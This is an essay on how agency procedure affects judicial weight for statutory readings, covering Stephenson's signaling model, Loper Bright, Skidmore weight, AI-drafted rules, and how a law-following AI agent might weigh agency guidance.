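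The signal can also be wasteful. The model allows another outcome, in which the court infers nothing from procedure and the agency always acts informally. With δ at 1 and no discount, the agency stretches every reading to 0.5. On an issue with an importance of 0.8, it gains 0.40 this way, but only 0.36 in the signaling outcome, where it uses formal procedure because the court would otherwise treat the issue as trivial. The same formulas show that, without a discount, signaling never leaves the agency better off than the informal outcome, and the court's average gain is zero in both. Formal procedure may have other benefits outside the model.

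### Other reasons to use formal procedure

The model's most important omission is any effect of the procedure on the agency's interpretation. Stephenson accepts in a footnote that an adversarial or deliberative process might moderate that interpretation, but he sets this aside because the substitution effect would still push the other way. That is true, but the model cannot show which effect is larger, and he left empirical testing to others. His result describes one influence on agencies with the rest held constant.

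Gersen, in *Substitution Strategies* (2007), doubted that the prediction fits what agencies do. If agencies take on the burden of formal procedure only to gain latitude, they should almost never do so for plausible readings. Gersen thought most readings adopted through notice and comment were probably plausible, and that lawyers overlook them because they produce little interesting litigation. Implausible readings should also be rare in guidance documents, but he saw plenty of them there.

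Stephenson had anticipated part of this objection. An agency may already prefer the reading a court finds most plausible, or it may value the procedure enough to use it even with no prospect of judicial review. If such cases are as common as Gersen suspected, formal readings could be closer to the text on average even though substitution occurs. But Gersen offered only an impression of how common they are, so neither scholar established whether formal or informal readings are closer to the text in practice.

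Gersen also pointed out that a court can't tell how important an issue is to an agency from a procedure that Congress requires. An agency that must hold a hearing will hold one whether or not it cares about the issue. Even when an agency can choose, its options may be notice-and-comment rulemaking and formal adjudication, and Gersen was unsure which usually costs more. If they cost about the same, a court learns little from the choice. The objection is weaker when the agency could have issued a letter instead of a rule, since a letter clearly costs less.

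Tiller and Cross, in *Modeling Agency/Court Interaction* (2007), thought that agencies most likely use formal procedure to make their policies last. A later administration can change a formal rule only by making another, so the burden of rulemaking protects the earlier policy. An agency with this motive has some reason to choose a reading that courts will keep upholding, which may favor plausible readings. A rule may also be better evidence that the agency fears its successors than that the issue is important.

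### What judges see and want

Tiller and Cross objected more seriously to the model's picture of judges. Their earlier study of the courts of appeals had found that judges deferred between 33 and 81 percent of the time, depending on the politics of the judges and of the agency's action. A court that shares the agency's politics may approve its preferred reading anyway, so the agency has no reason to go through formal procedure. The signal might also make a hostile court less likely to defer, because liberal judges who learn that a rule is central to a conservative program have more reason to strike it down.

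Stephenson assumed that δ is never negative, so the model cannot represent a court that wants the agency's program to fail. The model still applies to judges with some respect for the agency's aims, but an agency seldom knows which judges will hear its case. Tiller and Cross argued that this uncertainty makes the choice of procedure much harder than it is in the model. Stephenson had acknowledged the problem and left it for later work.

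The Supreme Court has also sometimes given agencies less latitude on the most important issues, nearly the opposite of what the model predicts. Gersen cited its refusals to defer when the Food and Drug Administration claimed power over tobacco and when the Federal Communications Commission exempted some telephone companies from filing their rates. Stephenson had distinguished an issue's importance to the agency from its general importance, since general importance may make a court more insistent on the text and so reduce δ. The distinction is sound, but tobacco mattered greatly to both the agency and the country. If δ tends to fall as θ rises, an agency gains least from the signal on the issues that matter most to it.

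Another assumption is that the court can see exactly how far the agency has stretched the text. Tiller and Cross thought this unrealistic for informal documents. A manual can use vague language that the agency fills in later, case by case, where no single court sees the pattern. Public comment makes such stretching easier to notice. It also comes with legal duties, and failing to meet them gives a court additional grounds for reversal. Both points suggest that agencies gain less latitude from formality than the model predicts.

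A smaller puzzle, which Gersen raised, is that the stretch itself could also be a costly signal. Congress and the press may punish an agency for an absurd reading, perhaps with hearings or a smaller budget. If so, an agency could advance one to show how much it cares. Stephenson excludes this possibility by assuming that the court's estimate of importance does not depend on s.

### Rules drafted with AI

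Much of the cost of rulemaking is the staff time spent writing proposals, justifications and replies to comments. Large language models, AI systems that generate text on request, can produce such documents in minutes.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the U.S. Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 employees that the system could do 80 to 90 percent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said they did not need to be perfect or even very good, just "good enough."

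According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), led by Elon Musk, went further in 2025 and proposed using a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes using AI in rulemaking, describes a planned tool called SweetREX that could identify regulations to eliminate, draft the proposed and final rules, and analyze hundreds of thousands of comments. The agency using it would decide how much human oversight it received.

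Stephenson did not consider such a change, but his formulas can show what it might do. Suppose AI reduces k from 0.2 to 0.05, with δ still at 1 and α at 0. The threshold drops to 0.1, and the agency uses formal procedure for 90 percent of issues. After a formal act, the court estimates importance at 0.55 instead of 0.7, barely above the 0.5 it would guess with no information. An informal act becomes more revealing, because an agency that forgoes formal procedure when k is only 0.05 must care very little about the issue. The court's estimate after an informal act therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

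This calculation assumes that the court knows formal procedure has become easier. If judges kept allowing the old stretches of 0.7 and 0.2, the agency would still use formal procedure for 90 percent of issues, and the average stretch would rise from 0.50 to 0.65. Agencies would get latitude intended for important issues without the effort that used to show importance. It therefore matters whether outsiders can tell how an agency produced a rule. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported mounting concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

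Quick drafting would also weaken the motive that Tiller and Cross emphasized. If a later administration can draft a repeal in 20 minutes, the labor of rulemaking protects the earlier rule much less.

None of this shows that k has fallen by three-quarters, or by any particular amount. ProPublica found one rule that the Department of Transportation had drafted with AI, an unpublished Federal Aviation Administration rule. At the December demonstration, Gemini produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would enter the Code of Federal Regulations. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a broader effort, and one called it mostly marketing.

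An agency that drafts a rule quickly still has to supply its supporting evidence, consider comments and defend the rule in court. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that legal and policy experts usually do the work that officials hope to hand over to AI. Someone with the same knowledge has to check the result, because language models invent facts and citations. The Department of Transportation has had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so expert checking may have become harder just as drafting became easier.

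Some signals are harder to automate. Stephenson observed that his analysis also applies to the rank of the official who approves a reading, because senior officials' time is scarce. A secretary who personally works through a legal question still gives up hours she could have spent on something else. But her signature is a costly signal only if she does the work, and she will have less time for each rule if her department produces many more of them.

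### Comments written and sorted by machine

Agencies had already begun to delegate the other half of the process, reading the comments. They receive so many that they frequently hire contractors to read and summarize them, according to a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog. An AI model could presumably do this much faster. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026, Bloomberg Law) reported that several agencies were using or testing AI in rulemaking, mainly to manage comments. An extract published by the Society of Environmental Journalists gives the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as an example. Former officials warned in Lee's report that courts might overturn agency actions that had involved AI.

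AI also makes comments easier to write. Brookings notes that generative AI increases the chance that some comments do not come from real people. It adds that this matters less than one might think for measuring public opinion, because the number of comments was never a reliable guide to it, and agencies use comments mainly for substantive and technical information.

Automation could raise or lower k, the cost of rulemaking. An agency must answer every significant comment, and a company can now use software to generate hundreds of distinct objections in one afternoon of a lawyer's time. That raises k unless the agency's own software can sort the serious objections from the rest. If both sides automate, the record may become much longer without anyone having thought harder about the statute.

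The effect of machine-written comments on evidential weight depends on what they contain. If a machine finds a real contradiction between the proposed reading and another section of the statute, the agency should still answer it. But an account by an invented home-care worker of how often clients wake her at night is worthless, and it makes real accounts harder to trust. Public comment adds most to an agency's knowledge when it supplies firsthand facts like these, so fabricated comments weaken the best reason to think that the procedure improves a reading.

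Another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation blog makes the usual counterargument, that officials freed from menial work can spend more time on the substance of a rule. It also warns that an agency could use AI to complete the APA's steps without achieving their goals. AI may change less than this warning suggests because, as the first post argues, interest groups already comment mainly to preserve arguments for litigation. Where that is true, AI replaces a process that contributed little to the agency's reading of the law.

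Officials have also made commenting harder in at least one way. According to Skerry of Public Citizen, on August 8, 2025, the government disabled a connection that let organizations submit their supporters' comments directly to Regulations.gov, the official comment site. Some agencies have avoided the work of taking comments altogether. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) describes repeated disregard of notice and comment, including an executive order declaring it unnecessary for loosening the water-flow limits on showerheads.

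### When courts give agencies less latitude

The signal also depends on δ, which the end of Chevron deference in 2024 presumably reduced. If a court gives little weight to an agency's policy aims, formal procedure lets the agency stretch the statute only a little further. The table applies Stephenson's formulas to four combinations of cost and deference, with no informality discount. The values are illustrative, since nobody has measured k or δ.

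| Cost of procedure (k) | Weight on agency's aims (δ) | Issues handled formally | Court's estimate of importance after a formal act | Formal stretch | Informal stretch | Average stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 60% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 90% | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | none | – | – | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 75% | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

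With k at 0.2, the threshold reaches 1 when δ falls to 0.4. At or below that value of δ, no agency uses formal procedure to gain latitude, however much it cares about the issue. An informality discount lowers the cutoff, to 0.2 if the discount is total, because the agency then loses more by acting informally. Easier drafting can also make formal procedure worthwhile again, as the last row shows, although the agency gains much less latitude there than in the first row.

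An agency may still need a rule to bind people outside the agency, a reason the model omits. If that becomes the main reason to use notice and comment, a rule will mostly show that the agency wanted its reading to be binding.

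## What procedure counts for since Loper Bright

When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, it used *Mead* mainly as evidence against that decision. The Court dismissed as a fiction the presumption that Congress wants agencies to resolve statutory ambiguities, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the justices had spent most of forty years limiting it. One limit was step zero, which he said had largely confined *Chevron* deference to rules made after notice and comment and decisions made after formal adjudication. Among the other limits he listed, an agency lost deference if it had used a defective procedure or if the question had great economic and political significance. He also cited the articles by Bressman and Brookins on how courts of appeals had avoided these questions.

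Roberts objected that procedure has no bearing on what a statute means, not that *Mead* had ranked the procedures wrongly. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a statute's meaning does not change "just because the agency has happened to offer its interpretation" through the procedures that used to earn deference. Every statute has a best reading, and judges have to look for it whether the agency gave its interpretation in a rule or a letter.

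*Mead*'s test only decided whether *Chevron* applied, so it lost its purpose when *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, and the Court had no need to overrule it separately. *Mead* also held that an agency's reading can receive *Skidmore* weight, and that holding survives. *Skidmore* weight is now the most a court gives an agency's reading unless Congress has delegated the choice to the agency.

### Age, expertise and delegation

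The Loper Bright majority gave several reasons for respecting an agency's reading, none of them procedural. One is that officials adopted the reading at about the time Congress passed the statute and have kept to it since. The Court traced this idea to an 1827 decision. In 1878 it had added that these officials were usually able men who knew the subject and had often drafted the laws they later interpreted. A letter written in the year of the statute and followed ever since therefore has an advantage that a rule issued last year about an old statute lacks, no matter how many comments the agency answered.

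The Court also considered the age of an agency's interpretation in *Davies Warehouse Co. v. Bowles* (1944), which Roberts cited. It declined to defer to the federal Price Administrator on whether a warehouse was a "public utility" exempt from price controls because his view had "hardly seasoned or broadened into a settled administrative practice."

Expertise is another reason to give weight to an agency's reading, but a limited one. Roberts wrote that agencies have no special competence in resolving statutory ambiguities. Their readings may be especially informative when they rest on facts within their expertise, such as how home-care workers spend their nights. Public comment can help an agency collect such facts, and a published statement of reasons can record them. But a court can give the same credit to facts and reasons that appear in a letter.

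Roberts also quoted *Skidmore*'s list of factors, which includes thoroughness, sound reasoning and consistency. The list does not mention formality, which Souter had included as a factor in *Mead*. But the list is open-ended, so a judge who thinks a particular procedure made a reading more persuasive can still take the procedure into account.

Delegation is different because it can give the agency's choice legal authority. For instance, Congress lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define by regulation the "substantial safety hazard" that companies must report. Other statutes tell an agency to regulate where it finds regulation "appropriate", which gives it some flexibility.

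Procedure still matters here, but it is no longer a general sign of delegation, as it was in *Mead*. Roberts looked for the delegation in the statute, so an agency cannot acquire interpretive power merely by choosing notice and comment. But if the statute requires the agency to define a term "by regulations", the agency presumably has to issue a regulation to use that power. If the Commission described a substantial safety hazard only in a letter to one power plant, the letter would give its opinion of what the words mean but would not have the force of a definition.

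Formal hearings still have an advantage on questions of fact. Under the APA, courts must uphold an agency's factual findings in a formal proceeding if substantial evidence supports them. The statute provides no deferential standard for questions of law, and Roberts took the omission as a sign that courts shouldn't defer on them. Scalia had made a similar point about hearings in *Mead*.

The majority used the same distinction to explain two decisions from the 1940s that looked like early versions of *Chevron*. In the newsboys case, the labor board had applied the word "employee" to particular working arrangements. In *Gray v. Powell* (1941), the Court accepted an agency's conclusion that a railroad with its own arrangements for getting coal from several mines was not a coal "producer". The Court then interpreted another phrase in the same statute without deferring. Roberts said that courts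 had deferred only where applying a term was closely tied to finding facts, and even then not consistently.

The distinction between interpreting a statute and applying it to facts is hard to draw. Whether a newspaper seller is an "employee" depends on both how he works and what Congress meant by the word. An agency may therefore get more deference if it presents its reading as a conclusion about one set of facts than if it states the same reading as a general proposition.

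### Rules that bind people but not judges

A valid notice-and-comment rule still binds the people it regulates, as in the payroll example. But *Loper Bright* changed their chance of winning a challenge to the rule's reading of the statute, so when they can bring one matters more.

In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp.* (2025), the Supreme Court dealt with this question for several agencies at once. A federal statute prohibits businesses from sending unsolicited advertisements to a "telephone facsimile machine" without telling recipients how to opt out. Recipients can sue for at least $500 per fax. McKesson, a healthcare company, sent such advertisements through a subsidiary in 2009 and 2010, and a chiropractic practice sued in 2014 for itself and other recipients. Some had received the faxes on ordinary machines and others through online services.

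While the case was pending, an unrelated company asked the Federal Communications Commission whether the statute covered online fax services. The Commission answered in a 2019 declaratory ruling that it did not. The trial court believed it had to follow the ruling, so it rejected the claims about online faxes and ended the class action. The chiropractors were left with claims over twelve faxes and $6,000 in damages. The court of appeals affirmed.

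The justices reversed, six to three. The dispute concerned the Hobbs Act, a 1950 statute that gives people sixty days to challenge certain agency orders in a court of appeals. It also gives those courts "exclusive jurisdiction" to "determine the validity" of the orders. McKesson and the federal government argued that a trial court therefore could not later question the Commission's reading. Justice Kavanaugh replied that the phrase refers to a judgment declaring an order valid or invalid. A trial court that disagrees with the Commission issues no such judgment and decides only whether one defendant is liable under the correct reading of the statute the Commission interpreted. The court must work out that reading with "appropriate respect" for the agency's.

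Kavanaugh thought it unfair to expect everyone whom an order might someday affect to sue within sixty days or permanently lose the right to dispute it. He also relied on the APA, which lets people contest an agency's action when someone sues to enforce the law against them, unless they had an earlier, adequate, and exclusive opportunity for review. The federal government had warned, in effect, that courts might disagree with one another, but he answered that such disagreements are common and that the Supreme Court can resolve them.

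The Commission had not held a trial-like hearing or issued a regulation, but nothing in the majority's reasoning suggests that doing either would have bound the trial court. The Hobbs Act route covers rules as well as orders, and Kavanaugh treated them alike. He distinguished instead between statutes that bar later challenges and statutes that do not. The Clean Air Act, for example, generally allows sixty days to challenge a covered rule and then forbids courts to review it in an enforcement case. The Toxic Substances Control Act expressly allows for later review. The Hobbs Act does not address the question, and the Court held that later review is therefore permitted.

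Suppose a factory and a telephone marketer each violate a rule that went through notice and comment, and the government sues them five years later. The marketer can argue that the Commission misread its statute. The factory generally cannot argue this about a Clean Air Act rule, even if a court would now agree. The factory's rule binds more firmly because Congress barred later challenges to it, though the two agencies may have used identical procedures.

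The case also shows that an agency's favorable reading may not protect a business from liability. The Commission's ruling favored McKesson, but a private party could still ask a court to read the statute more strictly. McKesson had not relied on the ruling, since it sent the faxes about a decade earlier. A company that begins sending advertisements because an agency has said they are lawful takes a greater risk.

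The table gives the present effect of the main forms, assuming that no statute bars a later challenge.

| Form of the document | Who must comply with it | What its reading of the law counts for in court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice-and-comment rule that uses a delegated power to define a term | Everyone within its terms | The court respects the agency's choice if it is within the delegation and properly reasoned |
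| Other notice-and-comment rule that interprets a statute | Everyone within its terms, until a court sets it aside | Skidmore weight; the court decides on the best reading |
| Decision after formal adjudication | The parties, subject to review | Skidmore weight on the law; courts accept factual findings that substantial evidence supports |
| Precedential decision of the Board of Immigration Appeals | The parties, and immigration judges in later cases | Skidmore weight; judges disagree about how much |
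| Declaratory ruling | Varies with the ruling | Skidmore weight; it does not bind a trial court in a later suit |
| Customs ruling letter | Customs and the importer who received it, until Customs changes it | Skidmore weight |
| Opinion letter, manual or guidance document | Nobody outside the agency | Skidmore weight |
| Amicus brief | Nobody | Skidmore weight, though probably little for a reading invented to defend the agency's own conduct |

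### How courts of appeals treat form

Skidmore weight appears in most rows, but judges disagree about what it involves. Much of the argument concerns the immigration case of Christian Lopez, who came to the United States from Mexico as a small child. He later pleaded guilty under a Reno, Nevada, ordinance to four petty thefts committed on four days in May 2019. The government can deport a noncitizen who has committed two or more "crimes involving moral turpitude" that did not arise from a single scheme. Lopez argued that his convictions did not qualify because the ordinance also covered people who take property temporarily.

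In 2016, the Board of Immigration Appeals revised its earlier distinction between permanent and temporary takings in a precedential decision about shoplifting. It surveyed the law of all fifty states and concluded that many temporary takings are as culpable as permanent ones. Under the revised test, a theft involved moral turpitude if the thief meant to deprive the owner permanently or to substantially erode the owner's property rights.

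Before *Loper Bright*, the Ninth Circuit would have given the Board's decision *Chevron* deference because the Board had published it. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), the panel instead asked how much weight the decision deserved under *Skidmore*. It took the factors from an earlier case, and they still included the agency's "formality" along with its care, consistency and expertise, so formality can still be a reason for respect in that court. But the panel's stated reasons for respecting this decision concerned the quality of the work. The Board had been thorough, had explained its change of position, and had reached a result that fitted the court's own cases and the Model Penal Code, a widely used model for state criminal law.

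The panel also noted that it had upheld the Board's readings under *Skidmore* when the Board had faced a relevant question and resolved it "after reasoned consideration". This resembles Souter's interest in deliberation because it concerns how the Board reached its decision. But a careful agency can still be wrong, so a court that relied only on that care would not satisfy *Loper Bright*. The panel said it had also evaluated the statute independently and found the Board's reading correct.

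Lopez asked the full court to rehear the case, and two law professors, Michael Kagan and Christopher Walker, supported him in an amicus brief. According to WilmerHale (2024), the law firm that filed the brief, they argued that the panel had improperly revived Chevron deference. Kagan repeated the criticism in Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End*, saying that the panel had adopted the Board's reading without doing its own analysis of which reading was best.

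When the full Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *Lopez v. Bondi* in August 2025, Judge Bumatay dissented. He argued that the panel should have first asked what the statute meant, and consulted the Board only if the text left some doubt. Instead, it had started by asking whether the Board's reading deserved respect. In his view, an agency's reading has the same kind of influence as a good amicus brief or another circuit's opinion, and a judge adopts it only if she finds it convincing.

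Bumatay thought the agency's reading deserved particularly little respect in this case because the Board had reversed itself although Congress had not changed the law, and because it had no special expertise in history, criminal law or morality. He also objected that the panel gave the Board Skidmore weight on a separate question about pardons, even though the panel itself had found the statute's language plain.

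He made a good point about the order of the questions. The panel described the Board's reasoning before giving its own view, so it is hard to tell whether it would have reached the same reading unaided. But he exaggerated when he wrote that the panel had offered no independent analysis, since it compared the Board's reading with several of its own precedents. His alternative was also unfinished. He admitted that defining moral turpitude is difficult and proposed starting with what the phrase meant when it entered immigration law, but he did not say whether a petty theft like Lopez's would qualify.

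The Fourth Circuit (2025) explained that the Board's precedential decisions no longer receive *Chevron* deference but may be entitled to respect under *Skidmore*. By singling out precedential decisions, the court left some role for formality, but it did not guarantee those decisions any weight.

In *Yajure Hurtado*, the Board held that people who entered the country without inspection could not be released on bond while their cases continued. The Eleventh Circuit gave this reading no deference. AILA's *Using Loper Bright to Advocate for Your Clients in Immigration Cases* reports that the court interpreted the detention statutes independently and rejected the Board's reading, as the Second Circuit had. AILA, the American Immigration Lawyers Association, published the account to help its members use *Loper Bright* against the government.

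In *Mayfield v. Department of Labor* (2024), a case about a notice-and-comment rule on overtime, the Fifth Circuit doubted that *Skidmore* still had any role. It reasoned that deference is unnecessary when the agency's reading is the best one and undeserved when it isn't. Like Scalia's objection to *Skidmore*, this reasoning does not help a judge who has yet to decide which reading is best. The Department still won, because the court found that Congress had expressly delegated to it the power to define the overtime exemption at issue.

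These cases show how courts reason but not how often agencies now win. Most of them also concern immigration, where the legal question seldom depends on technical facts. A court might give more weight to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's reading of a law on reactor safety, whatever kind of document it appeared in.

### Readings that won before 2024

*Mead*'s ranking of procedures still affects some cases because *Loper Bright* left earlier decisions under *Chevron* standing. If an agency's reading qualified for deference because of the procedure used to issue it, and a court upheld it, that decision may still bind a lower court that would reject the reading today.

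Lopez argued that his thefts, all within two weeks, were part of a single scheme. Under the Board's reading, crimes that are each complete and distinct do not form a single scheme, even if the offender planned them together. The Ninth Circuit had accepted this reading under *Chevron* in *Szonyi v. Whitaker* (2019). The *Lopez* panel acknowledged that the reading was in tension with a 1959 decision of the court, but it considered itself bound by *Szonyi* unless the Board adopted a new interpretation.

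Bumatay thought the Board had misread the statute. Mid-twentieth-century dictionaries defined a scheme as a plan, and a plan can include several separate crimes. He also argued that *Loper Bright* had protected only the Supreme Court's own earlier decisions, so the panel was free to abandon *Szonyi* and had a duty to do so.

He found the panel's treatment of another precedent even stranger. In 2009, the Ninth Circuit had deferred to the Board's old view that only permanent takings involve moral turpitude. The panel overruled that decision because the Board had since changed its view, but kept *Szonyi* because the Board's view there had stayed the same. The distinction is defensible, since a precedent based on an agency's view loses some of its support when the agency abandons that view. But it lets the Board influence which of the court's precedents survive, even after the Supreme Court told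 judges to interpret statutes themselves.

*Loper Bright and Stare Decisis in the Ninth Circuit*, a commentary by the advocacy group Americans for Prosperity Foundation, describes how a different Ninth Circuit panel, in *Murillo-Chavez v. Bondi*, also noted a tension between exercising independent judgment and following the many earlier decisions that had deferred to the Board on moral turpitude.

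### Whether an agency's expertise earns weight

McGinnis and Pillari (2026) argue in their working paper, *Against Deferential Skidmore*, that courts should stop giving agencies' readings of statutes extra weight for expertise. They distinguish two versions of *Skidmore*. Under the "educational" version, a judge learns what she can from the agency and gives its reading as much weight as its reasons deserve. Under the "deferential" version, she gives it additional weight because it comes from an expert agency. They think only the educational version is lawful, and that an agency's expertise is "a source of illumination, not authority."

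They suggest that the Court in *Skidmore* respected the Administrator's views because employers needed to rely on them to avoid liability for back pay. On their account, courts turned the case into a general doctrine about expertise only after Congress had passed the APA in 1946, so Congress could not have written that doctrine into the statute. They also object that the government is usually a party to these cases, so giving its reading extra weight gives it an advantage that an opponent with equally good experts does not get.

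McGinnis and Pillari's most interesting argument is that an agency's scientists and investigators can explain what they know to a judge, so she doesn't need to take the agency's conclusion on trust. They already have to explain it to the lawyers and officials who write a rule.

They make an exception for officials who interpreted a statute when it was new. Those officials knew things about its passage that a modern judge cannot recover, so courts may give their readings more weight than their recorded reasons alone would justify. That seems right, but it means everyone accepts that a reading can be good evidence because of who adopted it, if those people knew something they cannot fully pass on. The disagreement is only about whether present-day agencies have such knowledge.

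Agencies probably do sometimes have reasons for a reading that they cannot fully convey to a court. An office that has investigated thousands of employers can report its findings in a brief, but a judge with a few weeks for the case will not absorb everything that led its staff to prefer one reading. She can reasonably treat their settled view as some evidence that the reading is correct. This argument is much weaker for the Board of Immigration Appeals' reading of "moral turpitude", because the Board drew its reasons from criminal codes and court decisions that judges can read for themselves.

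McGinnis and Pillari acknowledge that most scholars who have written on the subject think *Skidmore* deference survives. They cite Daniel Deacon, who argued that it can still determine the outcome of cases, particularly when the agency has long held its view, and Michael Asimow, who proposed giving agency expertise substantial weight when circumstances justify it. Walker takes a middle position in *Some Thoughts on Skidmore Weight After Loper Bright*, published in Notice & Comment, observing that the Court seemed to preserve some kind of weight or respect while carefully avoiding the word "deference".

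McGinnis and Pillari count the Fourth and Ninth Circuits as courts that still defer. Their evidence for the Fourth is a short unsigned decision from January 2025, in which the court told a trial court to reconsider a prison regulation dispute and assess how persuasive the Bureau of Prisons' interpretation was. That instruction is also compatible with the educational version, so it is weak evidence of a split between the circuits.

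Under either version, procedure by itself would now count for little. A judge who follows McGinnis and Pillari would read the agency's answers to public comments but give no weight to the fact that the law required them. A judge who favors deference might give an agency some credit for formality, but scholars who defend deference mostly emphasize expertise and long practice, which an agency can show in a letter.

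Deference could also continue through delegation. The Congressional Research Service suggested in December 2024 that agencies might lose fewer cases than people expected if courts became more willing to find that statutes delegate authority. Congress could also write more express delegations. The *Lopez* panel mentioned one possible delegation, a provision that the Attorney General's rulings "with respect to all questions of law shall be controlling". The panel did not decide whether these words delegate power to interpret immigration law, and Bumatay noted that the government had not claimed they did. The words may mean only that the Attorney General prevails when other officials disagree with him. If a court read them more broadly, the decisions the Board makes on his behalf could again bind judges as well as the people whose cases it decides.

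## Should an AI agent weigh a reading by its procedure?

*Mead* and *Loper Bright* address how judges should treat an agency's reading of a statute. They are less useful to the home-care company's payroll agent, which has to decide before payday how far to trust a bulletin about sleeping time. Researchers who want AI agents to obey the law have started to ask how an agent should work out what the law requires, but they have written more about courts than about agencies.

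### Whose reading counts in law-following AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that in high-stakes settings such as government, developers should be required to build AI agents that refuse to break the law even when the person or organization they act for tells them to. The article compares two ways such an agent could judge whether an action is legal. It could rely on its own reading of the statutes and cases, but it might then reach "radically unorthodox legal conclusions" and unsettle the legal order by acting on them. Or it could predict how a court would probably decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this more intuitively appealing because it ties the agent to a human institution that already has the job of resolving legal disputes.

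One difficulty with prediction is that many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court. Another is that the agent has to ignore some ways of affecting the outcome, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to grant a pardon. O'Keefe and his co-authors compare the agent to a federal judge who must apply unclear state law by predicting how the state's highest court would rule. The judge may not base that prediction on the fact that one of the court's justices takes bribes.

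The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) also suggests that agents might judge legality by predicting how courts would rule. It adds that explanation matters, since people need to know the reasons for an agent's decision in order to contest it. It leaves open whether an agent should interpret a statute by its words (textualism) or its aims (purposivism). *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats the interpretive method as a choice for designers, along with which jurisdiction's law the agent follows and how certain its compliance has to be.

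No published work appears to address how much an AI agent should trust an agency's rule compared with its opinion letter, though some papers connect administrative law with AI in other ways. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses methods of legal interpretation, and techniques modeled on agency rulemaking, to clarify the written principles that developers give their AI systems. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws lessons from administrative law about letting AI systems govern other AI systems. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) concerns how courts should review agencies that use AI. The comparison of policies, the procedure and the numbers that follow are therefore the author's own argument.

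### Four policies for an agent

An agent could give a reading more weight when the agency adopted it through a more formal procedure, so that a final rule counts for more than a letter and a letter for more than a brief. The main advantage of this policy is that people can check whether the agent followed it. An auditor can easily see whether the agent ranked a rule above a letter, but would struggle to tell whether it judged the quality of two legal arguments correctly. Formal publication also offers some protection against forgery, because a final rule appears in the Federal Register, while a letter that a user pastes into a prompt could have come from anyone.

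This policy confuses binding force with evidential weight. It would rank a two-year-old rule that reversed its predecessor above a bulletin that investigators have applied for decades. Agencies may also reserve their bolder readings for rules, as Stephenson's model predicts. And since 2024, judges have had much less reason to prefer a reading because of its form.

An agent could instead scale its trust by the quality of the agency's reasons. This is closest to what judges must do under *Skidmore*, and it gives a carefully reasoned bulletin the credit it deserves. Kolt and colleagues value reason-giving in law partly because it lets the public oversee officials whose decisions people cannot watch as they happen. Published reasons similarly let an agent look for the step where an argument fails.

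But an agent that grades reasons is relying on its own legal judgment, which carries the risk of unorthodox conclusions that O'Keefe and his co-authors describe. The grade also depends on the interpretive method. A textualist agent might mark the Administrator's bulletin down for its limited discussion of the word "work", while a purposivist one might rate it highly for its analysis of how free employees are while they wait. The agent's principal has an interest in the grade too, and the agent can find fault with almost any letter that would cost the principal money. O'Keefe and his co-authors note that outsiders need some way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow the law or only rationalizing.

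The third policy is to predict what courts or enforcers will do. Predicting courts gives the agent a definite question, and later decisions can prove its answer wrong. The agent can also use every kind of evidence, including the agency's reasons and the procedure the agency followed. But the policy is incomplete because it admits all this evidence without specifying how much weight each kind deserves.

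Predicting what enforcers will do is easier, because agencies often announce their priorities, but it is a worse guide to what the law requires. If the Wage and Hour Division has no investigators available, the payroll agent can predict that nobody will visit, but it still won't know whether the employees are owed overtime. Private parties can also sue, as the suit against McKesson showed.

The simplest policy is to follow every official reading, regardless of how formal it is. An agent that did so would rarely get its principal into trouble with the agency and would have little room to rationalize. The policy would also take little computation, which matters when an agent makes thousands of small decisions a day. A cautious employer might well choose it for its own payroll.

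A general policy that AI agents obey official guidance would give letters and manuals a force that Congress never gave them. If most employers used agents that obeyed every opinion letter, one official could change the pay of millions of people without inviting public comment. The Institute for Law & AI warns that automated compliance could make rarely enforced rules more burdensome than legislators intended. The same could happen with guidance that officials wrote with exceptions in mind. Official readings also conflict, and some permit conduct that a court would find illegal. Kolt and colleagues add that AI systems that never contested entrenched interpretations of law would create new and perhaps harder problems.

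When an agency document isn't binding, the best aim for an AI agent seems to be to predict how courts will rule, mainly from the agency's reasons and experience. Procedure should matter less in that prediction, though it matters much more in determining which documents bind.

Under federal tax law, private parties already weigh legal authorities by both form and reasoning. Taxpayers who have understated the tax due can reduce a penalty by showing "substantial authority" for their position. The Minnesota Department of Revenue's *Reductions to Substantial Understatement Penalty* (2022) reproduces the federal rule, under which an authority's weight depends on its relevance, its persuasiveness and the type of document. The Tax Adviser lists the types that count, from statutes and court cases to private letter rulings issued after October 1976. An older federal regulation, *26 CFR 1.6661-3*, ordinarily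 gave less weight to an authority that only stated a conclusion, and allowed a well-reasoned construction of the statute to count as substantial authority without other support.

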